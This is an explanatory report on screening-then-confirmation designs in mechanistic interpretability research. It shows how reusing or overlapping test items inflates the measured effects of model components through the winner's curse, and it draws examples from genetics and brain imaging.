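# Screening and confirmation in research on model internals: showing that the two sets of items do not overlap

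## What a screening-then-confirmation study is

A screening-then-confirmation study has two stages. Researchers measure many candidates on one set of test items and keep the few with the strongest results, then measure those few again on a second set. In research on the inside of language models, the candidates are parts of the network, and the researchers want to know which of them produce a certain behaviour, such as recalling a fact or copying a name from earlier in the text. This research is called mechanistic interpretability, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines broadly as any work that tries to describe a model's internals.

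### The parts of a model and how researchers test them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one. The model computes these scores by passing the text through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers these parts output while the model processes a text are its activations.

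A component is any part of the model that researchers single out for a test, such as an attention head, a layer, a neuron, a learned feature, or a direction in activation space. A feature is an interpretable property of the input that the activations encode, such as the text being in French. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a vector of activations into a longer vector with only a few nonzero entries. Ideally each entry stands for one feature, though Rai and colleagues call evaluating these features an open problem. A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train on activations to predict whether a property is present. A successful probe shows only a correlation, since activations can encode a property that does not affect the model's output.

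To find out whether a component matters for the output, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation removes the component's contribution, usually by replacing its activation with zeros or with an average over other texts. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's activation on a different text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" while the researchers store its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in" twice, the second time with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer "Paris" returns in the last run, that component probably matters for it. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, and the researchers check whether the output shifts as they intended.

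All of these interventions need a measure of how much the output changed. A common one is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) explains the measure with an example prompt, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to". Bob is the right continuation, so the logit difference is Bob's logit minus Alice's. If an ablation lowers it by 1, the odds of Bob against Alice fall by a factor of about 2.7. Zhang and Nanda recommend the measure partly because it also detects components that push against the right answer, which a plain probability can miss.

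An item is one test input, usually a prompt or a matched pair of prompts, on which researchers measure such a change. The effect of a component is the change averaged over items. For item *i* and head *j*, with LD for the logit difference and *n* for the number of items,

$$d_{ij} = \mathrm{LD}_i(\text{intact}) - \mathrm{LD}_i(\text{head } j \text{ ablated}), \qquad \bar d_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{ij}.$$

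### The funnel

Suppose a model has 28 layers of 28 attention heads, 784 in all, and a team wants to know which heads help it pick the right name. The team ablates each head in turn on 64 items, averages each head's effect across the items, and ranks the heads. It then ablates each of the top eight on 256 new items. A head's effect varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1 logit. This example is used again below with the same numbers.

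Erramilli ran a real study with nearly this design on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that also has 784 attention heads. The task was copying, so after "A red, B blue, C green" and some further text, a second "B" should lead to "blue". Erramilli first ranked the heads, without any intervention, by how strongly they attended to the right value relative to the two wrong ones. Erramilli then ablated only the top 32, one at a time, on a separate set of prompts, and kept eight. On 256 further prompts, ablating the selected heads lowered the model's preference for the right value by 3.454 logits on average, compared with 0.170 for control heads from the same layers.

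A smaller study, Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), has the same structure. Huang generated 200 copying examples for GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 attention heads, and split them in half before computing any head's effect. Huang used one half to pick the top five heads. On the other half, ablating those heads lowered the natural log of the right word's probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for ablating random sets of five heads.

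### Why researchers screen at all

Researchers screen first partly to save compute. Exact patching or ablation takes one intervention per component per prompt, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that a full sweep can require a prohibitive amount of compute for the largest models. In the running example, screening 784 heads on 64 items takes 50,176 ablated runs. Testing every head on 256 items would take 200,704 runs, whereas testing eight heads takes 2,048. Testing every feature in a sparse autoencoder would take far more, because a single autoencoder can contain tens of thousands of features.

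Many teams therefore use a screen that takes even less compute. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components on a prompt from one backward pass, the gradient computation that training also uses. The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly to the change, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) warns that the errors can be large. Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which the method produces false negatives, which are components whose real effect doesn't show up in the estimate. A component missed this way never reaches the more careful test. Other teams use several steps of increasing precision. For instance, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a screen over heads followed by activation patching of the top 50.

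Saving computing time cannot be the only reason researchers screen first, though. Huang's entire pipeline for GPT-2 small ran in 199 seconds on one ordinary processor, which is fast enough for anyone to test all 144 heads on every available item. Researchers would still choose the heads after looking at the results, because they usually start without a hypothesis about which head to test. Rai and colleagues distinguish targeted studies, in which researchers check whether a pre-defined feature is present, from open-ended ones, in which they try to find out what features there are. Researchers doing an open-ended study have to look at everything first.

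Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make a similar distinction between exploratory and confirmatory experiments, but they use "confirmatory" differently. By confirmatory patching they mean patching many components together to check that a proposed circuit (a set of components that jointly perform a task) is complete. Researchers could do that on the same prompts that suggested the circuit, whereas confirmation in this report always requires new items.

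Exploratory work is legitimate as long as nobody treats its results as a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for much stricter statistics in the field but exempts exploratory work because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. The screen in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. The paper treats these sets as targets for further experiments, whose interpretation is still to be established.

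### Noise in a model that repeats itself exactly

A language model with fixed weights computes the same logits every time it processes the same text, so talk of "noise" in such a study can sound odd. Huang reran each of three configurations and reproduced the saved result files byte for byte, apart from the time stamp. Yet Huang gives a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474 for the figure of 0.412 nats, so the interval must describe some uncertainty other than variation between reruns.

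The result is uncertain because it depends on which items the researchers happened to use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the usual approach for tests of model ability, which treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody has seen in full and aims to estimate the average over that population. The same reasoning applies to effects inside the model. Huang's interval comes from resampling the examples with replacement 2,000 times and recomputing the average each time, which shows how far the result would move with a different random draw of the same kind of examples.

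The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the population value. For independent items, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. In the running example, that is 1/√64 = 0.125 logits for the screen and 1/√256 = 0.0625 logits for the confirmation. A head with no effect in the population can therefore easily average 0.15 logits on the 64 screening items. Rerunning those items will give 0.15 again, which checks that the code works and the files are intact but provides no evidence about other items.

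A result can change when more items are tested. Huang also asked whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. With 200 examples, the advantage for copying was 0.139 nats. In a larger run with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the advantage was 0.056 nats, well within the range for random sets of heads. Repeating either run gives exactly the same result.

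Effects normally seem to vary between items. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured exact effects one input at a time and found them so variable that they describe a component's effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the effect of a steering direction also differs widely between inputs, and that much of the difference comes from answer position and the particular tokens in the prompt. In the running example, a head with an average effect of 0.3 logits and a standard deviation of 1 would, if the effects follow a bell curve, have a negative effect on about 38% of items, and ablating it would help the model on those items.

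It matters, too, which population the items come from. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the change in a circuit when researchers draw a new batch of prompts from the same source from the change when they rephrase the prompts. They trace the effect of rephrasing to the model itself, in which different templates tend to activate different circuits. More items from the old template would not reveal this. As Heimersheim and Nanda put it, patching results hold for the distribution of prompts behind them and support no statement beyond it. (Items from one template also tend to move together, which makes the simple square-root formula too optimistic.)

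A model run twice on the same input gives the same result, with two exceptions. When researchers score text that the model generates by random sampling, the sampling adds a second source of chance, so repeated runs help. Different software can also produce slightly different numbers from the same weights. Erramilli guarded against this by limiting the discovery stage to prompts on which two implementations of attention agreed.

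### Items that fit, items that choose and items that test

These studies use items for fitting, screening and confirmation, and people often confuse the three uses. Suppose a team trains a probe on the activations of each of a model's 28 layers. The items used to set the probes' weights are the fitting items. The team then compares the 28 probes on other items, the screening items, and picks the layer with the highest accuracy. To learn how accurate the chosen probe is, the team needs confirmation items, which were used for neither fitting nor screening.

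The usual mistake is to report the winning layer's accuracy from the comparison of layers and call it "held-out". The items were held out from the fitting, but researchers used them to choose the layer, so its accuracy on them will tend to be too high. The term "validation set" adds to the confusion, because in machine learning it normally means a set used to choose among candidates. Here, the screening set is the set of items that researchers use to choose which components go forward. The confirmation set is the set on which they test the chosen components, and it must not have been used for any earlier choice.

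Whether a study needs separate fitting items depends on the intervention. Overwriting a head with zeros requires no fitting, so two sets are enough in the running example. Overwriting it with an average does, because the average has to be computed from some set of items. For an experiment on GPT-2 small, Erramilli set aside 512 reference prompts for these averages, in addition to 192 training, 64 validation and 256 test prompts, and gave each group its own bank of 16 names. A set's name does not always match its use. In Erramilli's Qwen funnel, the "head-fitting" bank contained the prompts used to pick eight heads out of 32, which counts as choosing under the definitions above.

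### What the confirmation estimates

Researchers in other fields, including geneticists who scan the genome for variants linked to a disease, encountered the problem of choosing and testing on the same data earlier. Neuroscientists, including those in brain imaging, call it circular analysis or "double dipping", and Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) list it in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*.

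The remedy works because the confirmation items play no part in choosing the heads. In the running example, the team picks its eight heads using only the 64 screening items. If the 256 confirmation items are a separate draw from the same population, a chosen head's average over them is an unbiased estimate of its effect in that population. Its average over the screening items is biased, because the team chose the head for that high average, which is usually partly luck.

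The purpose of the confirmation is therefore to estimate an effect, and reporting only that it "replicated" discards most of the information. Suppose a head averaged 0.45 logits in the screen and 0.15 on the confirmation items, with a standard error of 0.0625 on the second figure. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.03 to 0.27. The effect is probably real but probably much smaller than the screen suggested, and the figure to report is 0.15. The confirmation gives no estimate for heads that fell below the screen's cutoff, so even if all eight selected heads are confirmed, the screen may have missed a ninth.

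## How reused items inflate an effect

A short calculation gives the size of the luck behind a head that comes top of a screen. Write the head's average over the screening items as

$$\bar d_j = \theta_j + e_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is its average effect in the whole population of items and $e_j$ is the error that comes from using these 64 items rather than others. If the team had named one head in advance, its error would average zero over repeated draws of items. But the team looks at all 784 averages and keeps the highest, and a head is more likely to be highest when its error is positive. Selection bias is the average error of the head that wins. Geneticists call it the winner's curse, a name that Jiang, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner’s curse on estimates*, trace to auctions. If every bid is an unbiased but imperfect estimate of what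 the lot is worth, the highest bid will generally be too high.

### The best of 784 heads that do nothing

Suppose that ablating any of the 784 heads changes nothing on average, that every head's effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and that the heads' errors are independent of each other. Each head's average over 64 items then follows a bell curve around zero, at least approximately, with a standard error of 0.125 logits. Let $\kappa_m$ be the expected value of the largest of $m$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 784 draws it is about 3.17, so the selection bias is

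$$b = \kappa_m \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 3.17 \times 0.125 \approx 0.40 \text{ logits}.$$

The top eight heads average about 0.33 logits, and the eighth has about 0.29. The team would therefore see a leading head more than three standard errors above zero even if no head in the model mattered.

The bias grows slowly with the number of heads. It would be 0.31 logits with 100 heads and about 0.52 with 32,768 sparse autoencoder features. The number of items matters more, since quadrupling it halves the bias. If the team ranks heads by the size of their effect regardless of sign, the top-ranked head's effect has an average size of about 0.42 logits.

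Real heads will not satisfy these assumptions. If some heads have effects that vary more between items than others, their averages are noisier and they will crowd the top of the ranking. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a prompt that happens to be easy to disrupt may show a large drop whichever head the team ablates. Suppose the errors of any two heads have a correlation of $r$. Each error then consists of a part common to all heads and a part of its own. The common part raises or lowers every head equally, so it can't change the ranking, and the bias shrinks to

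$$b = \sqrt{1-r}\;\kappa_m \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, that is 0.28 logits instead of 0.40. The common part averages zero over repeated screens, but in any single screen it moves all the top heads up or down together. So eight heads that look strong on the same 64 items are weaker evidence than eight independent results.

Hu and Tang (2026) tested this arithmetic directly, outside interpretability, in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, scored them on a small selection set, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. Their formula allows for correlated errors because all four candidates are compared with the same current version on the same items. In their data, the candidates shared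 roughly half of the error variance.

For the 72 changes that the loops accepted in the first round, the formula predicted that the measured gain would exceed the held-out gain by 9.0 percentage points with 16 selection items, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The observed differences were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The predictions matched only on average, and in individual settings they were several points too high or too low. Each round had only four candidates, so selecting among even a few candidates can produce a large bias when there are few items.

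Over whole runs of the loop the gap was larger. In a study whose design Hu and Tang had written down in advance, the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These loops reused the same selection set in every round, which adds a separate problem. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already competent, the reported gains with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0, so nearly all of the reported progress was selection bias. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items not used in the selection removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

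### Weak effects and strong effects

Some heads do matter, of course, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If the true effects of the heads follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and their errors are independent, the formula of Hu and Tang reduces to

$$b = (1-h^2)\,\kappa_m\sqrt{s^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}, \qquad h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

Here $h^2$ is the share of the variation among the measured averages that comes from true differences between heads. If $s$ is 0.125 logits, the same as the standard error, the winner averages 0.56 logits in the screen, and half of that comes from luck. If $s$ is 0.25, the winner averages 0.89, of which 0.18 comes from luck.

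This is an average over all the heads that might win, whereas the bias for a particular head depends on how far its true effect lies from the cutoff. Suppose that the team keeps every head whose average exceeds a fixed cutoff $c$. A head with true effect $\theta$ that gets through has an expected average of

$$\theta + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a=\frac{c-\theta}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}},$$

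where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. With a cutoff of 0.29 logits, a head with a true effect of 0.15 shows about 0.35 when it gets through, more than double. A head with a true effect of 0.3 shows 0.39. A head with a true effect of 0.6 shows 0.60, because it would have passed on almost any set of 64 items and needed no luck. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, distinguish the bias that comes from ranking from the bias that comes from a threshold. A screen that keeps the top eight has both, since the eighth head's average acts as the threshold.

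Geneticists have measured this pattern in large samples. Jiang and colleagues looked for genetic variants associated with body mass index among 367,644 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. They split the participants at random into three equal groups, selected variants in one group, and repeated the procedure 100 times. Variants in 359 regions of the genome passed the usual threshold at least once, but only seven regions had a variant that passed in all 100 splits.

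For each variant, Jiang and colleagues compared its average association in the splits where it passed with its average over all 100 splits. Variants that only just reached the threshold in their best split had associations 1.5 to 5 times too large when they passed. For variants whose best result was far beyond the threshold (a p-value of about 10⁻¹³), the associations were 10 to 25% too large. Averaging over the splits removes the chance effects of any one split but not those of who joined UK Biobank. Every version of the analysis found that higher body mass index raises the risk of coronary artery disease, so the inflation did not change the study's practical conclusion.

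A smaller example shows the bias with only one discovery sample and one replication. Zhou and Wright (2015), in *The projack*, reprint the results of a psoriasis study that tested about 480,000 variants in 1,350 patients and 1,400 controls, then followed up ten of the strongest in 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls. The measure is the odds ratio, for which 1 means no association. All ten odds ratios moved closer to 1 in the replication. The strongest barely changed, from 2.79 to 2.64. Two others started at 1.37, but one fell to 1.27 and the other to 1.09. No correction based on those two initial odds ratios alone could have distinguished them, so new data were needed to show which initial estimate was mostly luck.

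Selection bias can also make a sound finding look like a failed one. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, collected 1,652 attempted replications from 100 genetics papers. Based on the effect sizes in the discovery samples, about 91% should have reached the 5% significance level in the second sample, but only 48% did. Correcting the discovery effects for selection lowered the expected share to 54%, which was still too high. For the 39 papers that correctly reported the sample size for each variant and drew both samples from populations of the same continental ancestry, they predicted 458 successes out of 707 and observed 457. Roughly a third of those replications failed, and lack of statistical power accounted for the failures. A team could likewise mistake the earlier head, whose effect fell from 0.45 logits to 0.15,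 for a failed finding.

### When screening items return in the confirmation

The bias can also carry over into the confirmation. Suppose the team draws its 256 confirmation items from a file that still contains the 64 screening items, and all 64 end up in the new set.

Consider the head that won. Its deviations from its true effect on the 64 screening items have an expected average of $b$, and since nothing distinguishes one of these items from another in advance, each has an expected deviation of $b$. An unrelated new item has an expected deviation of zero. An exact copy of a screening item has the same deviation as the original, so its expected value is $b$ again. A reworded version lies in between. If the deviations of an item and its near-copy have a correlation of $\rho$ and the same spread, and the expected deviation of the copy is proportional to that of the original, then the copy's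 expected deviation is $\rho b$. Averaging over a confirmation set in which a share $f$ of the items are related to screening items gives

$$\text{bias of the confirmation mean} = f\,\rho\,b.$$

In this case $f$ is 64/256, or 0.25, $\rho$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.40, so the bias is about 0.10 logits.

A tenth of a logit sounds tolerable, but the standard error of the confirmation mean is only 0.0625. A one-sided test at the 5% level passes any head whose average exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 0.103 logits. A null head, meaning one with no true effect, that won the screen has an expected average of 0.099, almost at the line. To get the probability, measure both results in standard errors. The confirmation result is then

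$$z_{\text{conf}} = 0.5\,z_{\text{screen}} + 0.866\,z_{\text{new}},$$

where $z_{\text{new}}$ comes from the 192 new items and is an ordinary standard normal draw. The winner's $z_{\text{screen}}$ averages 3.17, and the result exceeds 1.645 about 47% of the time. A test that should pass a useless head once in 20 times passes this one nearly every other time. If all eight heads that went forward are null, about 2.8 of them pass on average, compared with 0.4 on clean items.

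Smaller overlaps inflate the effect less, but the inflation shrinks more slowly than one might hope. The table gives the results for the best of 784 independent null heads.

| Related items among the 256 | Correlation $\rho$ | Bias (logits) | Chance of passing a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 5% |
| 16 exact copies | 1 | 0.025 | 10% |
| 64 near-copies | 0.5 | 0.05 | 19% |
| 64 exact copies | 1 | 0.10 | 47% |

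Adding new items reduces the problem only slowly. If the team enlarges the confirmation set to 1,024 items and leaves the 64 old ones in, the bias falls to 0.025 logits, but the standard error falls too, so the best null head still passes 19% of the time. Correlation between heads reduces the bias somewhat. With $r = 0.5$ and all 64 items repeated among 256, the bias is 0.07 logits and the chance of passing is 29%.

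The value of $\rho$ concerns the head's effect and has no fixed relation to how similar two prompts look. Changing one name in a prompt might leave a head's effect almost unchanged or alter it completely. The correlation can even be negative, as with some splits of matched pairs, and the confirmation estimate is then too low. Overlap matters least for the heads whose effects are least in doubt. A head with a true effect of 0.6 logits has almost no selection bias to carry over, but overlap can determine whether a head near the cutoff passes.

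Researchers also create this overlap on purpose, by pooling the two stages to get a larger sample. Palmer and Pe'er report that genetics studies frequently combine the discovery and replication data in the effect they publish, and Zhou and Wright note that the combined results are again subject to the winner's curse. In the running example, a team that tested its heads on 192 new items and then added the original 64 to gain precision would have the 47% false-positive rate in the last row of the table.

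### Choosing the analysis instead of the component

The same bias arises when researchers choose between methods of analysis. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, studied it with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Researchers train classifiers on these measurements to predict, for example, whether the tissue is cancerous. Boulesteix and Strobl shuffled the diagnoses at random, so that the measurements no longer contained any information about them. They then tried 124 variants of ten standard methods, changing settings such as the number of genes and the criterion for choosing them.

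They evaluated each variant by cross-validation, which divides the samples into several parts and predicts each part with a classifier trained on the others. This was sound for any single variant, but the lowest error rate among the 124 had a median of 31% on shuffled colon cancer data and 41% on shuffled prostate cancer data. (Chance-level error can be below 50%, since always guessing the larger class is right more than half the time when the classes are unequal.) Reporting the accuracy of the best of 28 probes, as in the earlier example, inflates the result in the same way.

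A worse error is to choose the genes before the cross-validation begins. Among thousands of genes, some will match the diagnoses by chance across all the samples. If researchers pick those genes using every sample and only then set some samples aside, the chosen genes already fit the test samples. Boulesteix and Strobl left this mistake out of their experiment because others had documented it thoroughly, and Su, Hong and colleagues (2008), in *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, describe it as the most severe form of selection bias in the field. Su and colleagues avoided it by setting aside a third of the samples before choosing any genes, and repeated this 50 times for each of nine data sets. On a lymphoma data set with 58 patients, their classifiers were right between 48 and 52% of the time. An analyst who had chosen the genes using all 58 patients could easily have missed how poor this performance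 was.

### The dispute in brain imaging

The best-known dispute over this problem was in brain imaging. A scanner records activity in many thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers may correlate the activity in each voxel with a measure such as a personality score. If they keep only the voxels whose correlation exceeds a threshold and then report the average of those correlations, they have screened and measured on the same data. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that published correlations often exceeded 0.8, higher than the reliability of the measures should allow. (Two measures with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 should correlate at no more than about 0.75, even if the underlying traits match perfectly.) They asked the researchers behind 55 articles about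 their methods. According to Vul and colleagues, the vast majority of the implausibly high correlations came from screening and measuring on the same data.

Small samples make the inflation worse. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated two unrelated variables and found that the correlations that reached significance by chance ranged in size from roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 participants, and from roughly 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. A large correlation in a small study is therefore no sign of a strong relationship, because a small correlation could not have reached significance.

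Vul and colleagues asked researchers to reanalyse their data and received sharp replies. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the argument overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods of inference. They thought the field already knew its valid points, such as the need to account for the number of tests. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) likewise described the phenomenon as a form of selection bias that was neither new nor specific to brain imaging.

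Both sides had a point, because testing whether an effect exists differs from estimating its size. A strict enough threshold can keep null voxels, or null heads, from passing. In the running example, a threshold that limits the chance of any false positive among 784 heads to 5% lies at about 3.83 standard errors, or 0.48 logits. But if a head with a true effect of 0.3 logits passes, its measured effect will average about 0.53 logits. The stricter threshold therefore exaggerates a true but moderate effect more than the ordinary cutoff did. So a researcher can account properly for the number of tests and still publish a badly inflated correlation.

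### When the same data can serve twice

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) argue in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that statistics has no general rule against using data twice. An ordinary t-test takes both the average and the standard deviation from the same data, and it is valid because its critical values come from a distribution that allows for this. Devezer and colleagues think researchers need to compare their result with the distribution it would have under their full procedure, including any earlier look at the data. They say that proper conditioning, which means calculating probabilities with the earlier choice taken as given, makes the test valid again.

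Kriegeskorte and colleagues, whose 2009 definition of double dipping Devezer and colleagues quote, condemned the practice only where the test statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. Makin and Orban de Xivry say the same. A team that chose heads by the size of their weights, without running any items, could therefore test them on any items. A team might instead choose the heads whose effects vary most between items. If the effects follow a bell curve, the average of a sample is statistically independent of its spread, so this choice doesn't bias the averages. If the effects are skewed, the average and spread are no longer independent, and the choice can bias the averages.

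Two different measurements made on the same prompts are hard to show to be independent. Suppose a team ranks heads by how strongly they attend to the right word, as Erramilli did, but then, unlike Erramilli, ablates the top heads on the same prompts. The prompts on which a head happened to attend strongly might also be the ones on which removing it did the most damage. In that case, some of the luck in the ranking would carry over to the measured effect of ablation.

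When selection and test are not independent, the analysis can still be valid if it conditions on the selection. Devezer and colleagues describe a researcher who runs a one-sided test for a difference between two groups only after seeing that the first group has the higher average. With the usual threshold of 1.645 standard errors, the rate of false positives among the tests performed is 10% instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to 1.96 brings it back to 5%. The same logic applies to the best of 784 heads, though the adjustment is much larger. Under the assumptions used earlier, a null head that wins the screen exceeds 0.48 logits only 5% of the time. A team could therefore validly test its winner against that threshold on the original 64 items, without a second set.

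It would also be weak, since a head with a true effect of 0.3 logits exceeds 0.48 in only about 8% of screens. The two-stage design detects the same head about half the time, because the head passes a cutoff of 0.29 in about half of screens and then almost always passes an ordinary test on 256 new items. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the two-stage team has more items. If a team ran all 784 heads on all 320 items and applied the strict threshold, it would detect the head about 94% of the time, but it would need 250,880 ablated runs instead of 52,224. For a team with enough compute to do that, splitting the items makes detection less likely, so it would need a different reason to use a separate confirmation set.

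The main advantage of unrelated new items is that a team needs to know little about the selection and doesn't have to condition on it. A conditional analysis requires an explicit selection rule, and its result depends on getting that rule right. Zhou and Wright note that the usual conditional method in genetics needs a threshold fixed in advance, and that most of the ten psoriasis variants had not reached the threshold that the number of tests would require. When Forde and colleagues compared methods of correcting effect sizes, the widely used conditional ones tended to perform poorly. Many real selections also follow no explicit rule. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they no longer remember which came first, and nobody can condition on a process like that.

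## Choosing the unit of separation and splitting the items

New items protect a confirmation only if they are unrelated to the screening items, and two files that share no rows can still contain closely related items. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a split that failed this way in a project on recognising live music. Each row contained a pair of performances, and no pair appeared on both sides of the split. But a performance from the training pair (A, B) could appear again in the held-out pair (A, C), so the test still included performances the model had trained on.

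Prompts have the same problem, because researchers seldom write them one at a time. They fill templates with names, ask several questions about one document, translate a question into other languages, or have a model paraphrase it. Items made from the same source form an item family, and their results tend to be correlated. If a head has an unusually large effect on one question about a passage, it may well have a large effect on other questions about that passage, so some of the luck in the screen carries over to the confirmation even when the two use different questions.

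### Grouping the items

To keep related items in the same set, the team assigns whole groups of items instead of single rows. It first lists the factors it used to build the items, such as the template, the names, the source document, the original question and the parent of each paraphrase. It then links any two items that share a value of a factor that could affect the result. Items connected by a chain of links form one group. The team randomly assigns each group to screening or confirmation before measuring any component on any item, because afterwards it might unintentionally favour an assignment that suits its best heads.

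Two items can be linked only through a third. Suppose items 1 and 2 come from the same article, and items 2 and 3 are translations of the same question. Items 1 and 3 are not directly related, but if they go to different sets, item 2 will be related to an item in the other set, whichever set it joins. The team has to keep all three together or drop item 2.

Deciding which factors could affect the result is harder, since the team can't check this before it has measured anything. It can run a small pilot and put every family from the pilot into the screening set. It can also separate by any factor that is cheap to separate, whether or not the factor turns out to matter. The right unit depends on the intended claim as well. Meiklejohn's early classifier needed at least all copies of a performance on the same side, but a claim about unfamiliar concerts required keeping whole shows together, because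 songs from one show share a venue, a crowd and a recording source. (Near-duplicates that the build records do not reveal need a search of their own.)

### When the factors cross

Suppose the team in the running example builds its prompts from 8 templates and ordered pairs of 64 names, so that "Alice and Bob" and "Bob and Alice" count as different pairs. That gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs and 32,256 possible prompts. If the team draws 64 prompts at random for screening and independently draws 256 for confirmation, the expected number of prompts in both sets is

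$$\frac{64\times256}{32{,}256}\approx0.5,$$

and the chance of at least one is about 40%. Random generation therefore does not guarantee separate sets even at the level of whole prompts, though the team can easily find and replace an exact repeat.

The sets overlap far more in their templates and names than in whole prompts. All eight templates will almost certainly appear in both sets, and on average about 252 of the 256 confirmation prompts will contain at least one name that also appears in the screening prompts.

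Even a weak effect of the template can make this costly. Suppose that 5% of the variance in a head's effect lies between templates and the other 95% between prompts within a template. With eight templates used equally often, the variance of a head's average over 64 screening prompts is

$$\frac{0.05}{8}+\frac{0.95}{64}\approx0.0211,$$

which gives a standard error of 0.145 logits. The best of 784 independent null heads then has a selection bias of about 0.46 logits. Some 30% of that comes from the templates, in proportion to their share of the variance. If the team confirms the head on entirely new prompts from the same eight templates, that part returns in full, and the confirmation is too high by about 0.14 logits. Reusing all 64 screening prompts among the 256 gave a bias of 0.10 logits in the earlier calculation, so sharing only the templates can do more damage than sharing a quarter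 of the prompts.

A null head here is one whose average effect is zero across all the templates the team might have written. If the team is making a claim about only these eight templates, the 0.14 logits are a real effect in those templates and there is no bias to remove.

In this example, linking prompts that share a name puts all 32,256 prompts into a single group that the team cannot split, because Alice appears with Bob, Bob appears with Carol, and so on. The team has to divide the names and templates before building the prompts. Researchers who predict which proteins interact already work this way. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* divides the proteins into two parts before forming test classes, which keeps pairs from within one part separate from pairs that combine the two.

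If the team puts four templates and 32 names on each side, it can screen on any of the 3,968 prompts that combine a screening template with two screening names. The remaining prompts support different claims.

| Prompts used for confirmation | Possible prompts | A confirmed effect holds for |
|---|---|---|
| New names in old templates | 3,968 | Other names in the four screening templates |
| Old names in new templates | 3,968 | Other templates, with the 32 screening names |
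| New names in new templates | 3,968 | Other names and other templates |
| One old name and one new name | 16,384 | No clearly defined population of names |

A team that wants both factors to be new uses 3,968 prompts for each set and discards the rest, about three quarters of the total. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, do the same with drug-protein pairs, dropping any pair whose drug and protein fall in different sets. Their software also handles items that are similar to varying degrees. They prove that finding the split with the least similarity between sets of the desired sizes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Their program therefore first groups the items into a fixed number of clusters, then looks for the best way to assign whole clusters to sets.

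Separating items by only one factor can leave most of the leakage between the two sets. Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026), in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, retrained four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule. The original split had removed close relatives of the training enzymes from the test set but had not separated the molecules. FusionESP, one of the models, reached an AUC of 0.955 on that split. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The AUC was still 0.912 when clusters of similar enzymes were kept on separate sides. It fell to 0.724 when no molecule appeared on both sides, to 0.550 when similar molecules were also kept apart, and to 0.543 when both enzymes and molecules were separated.

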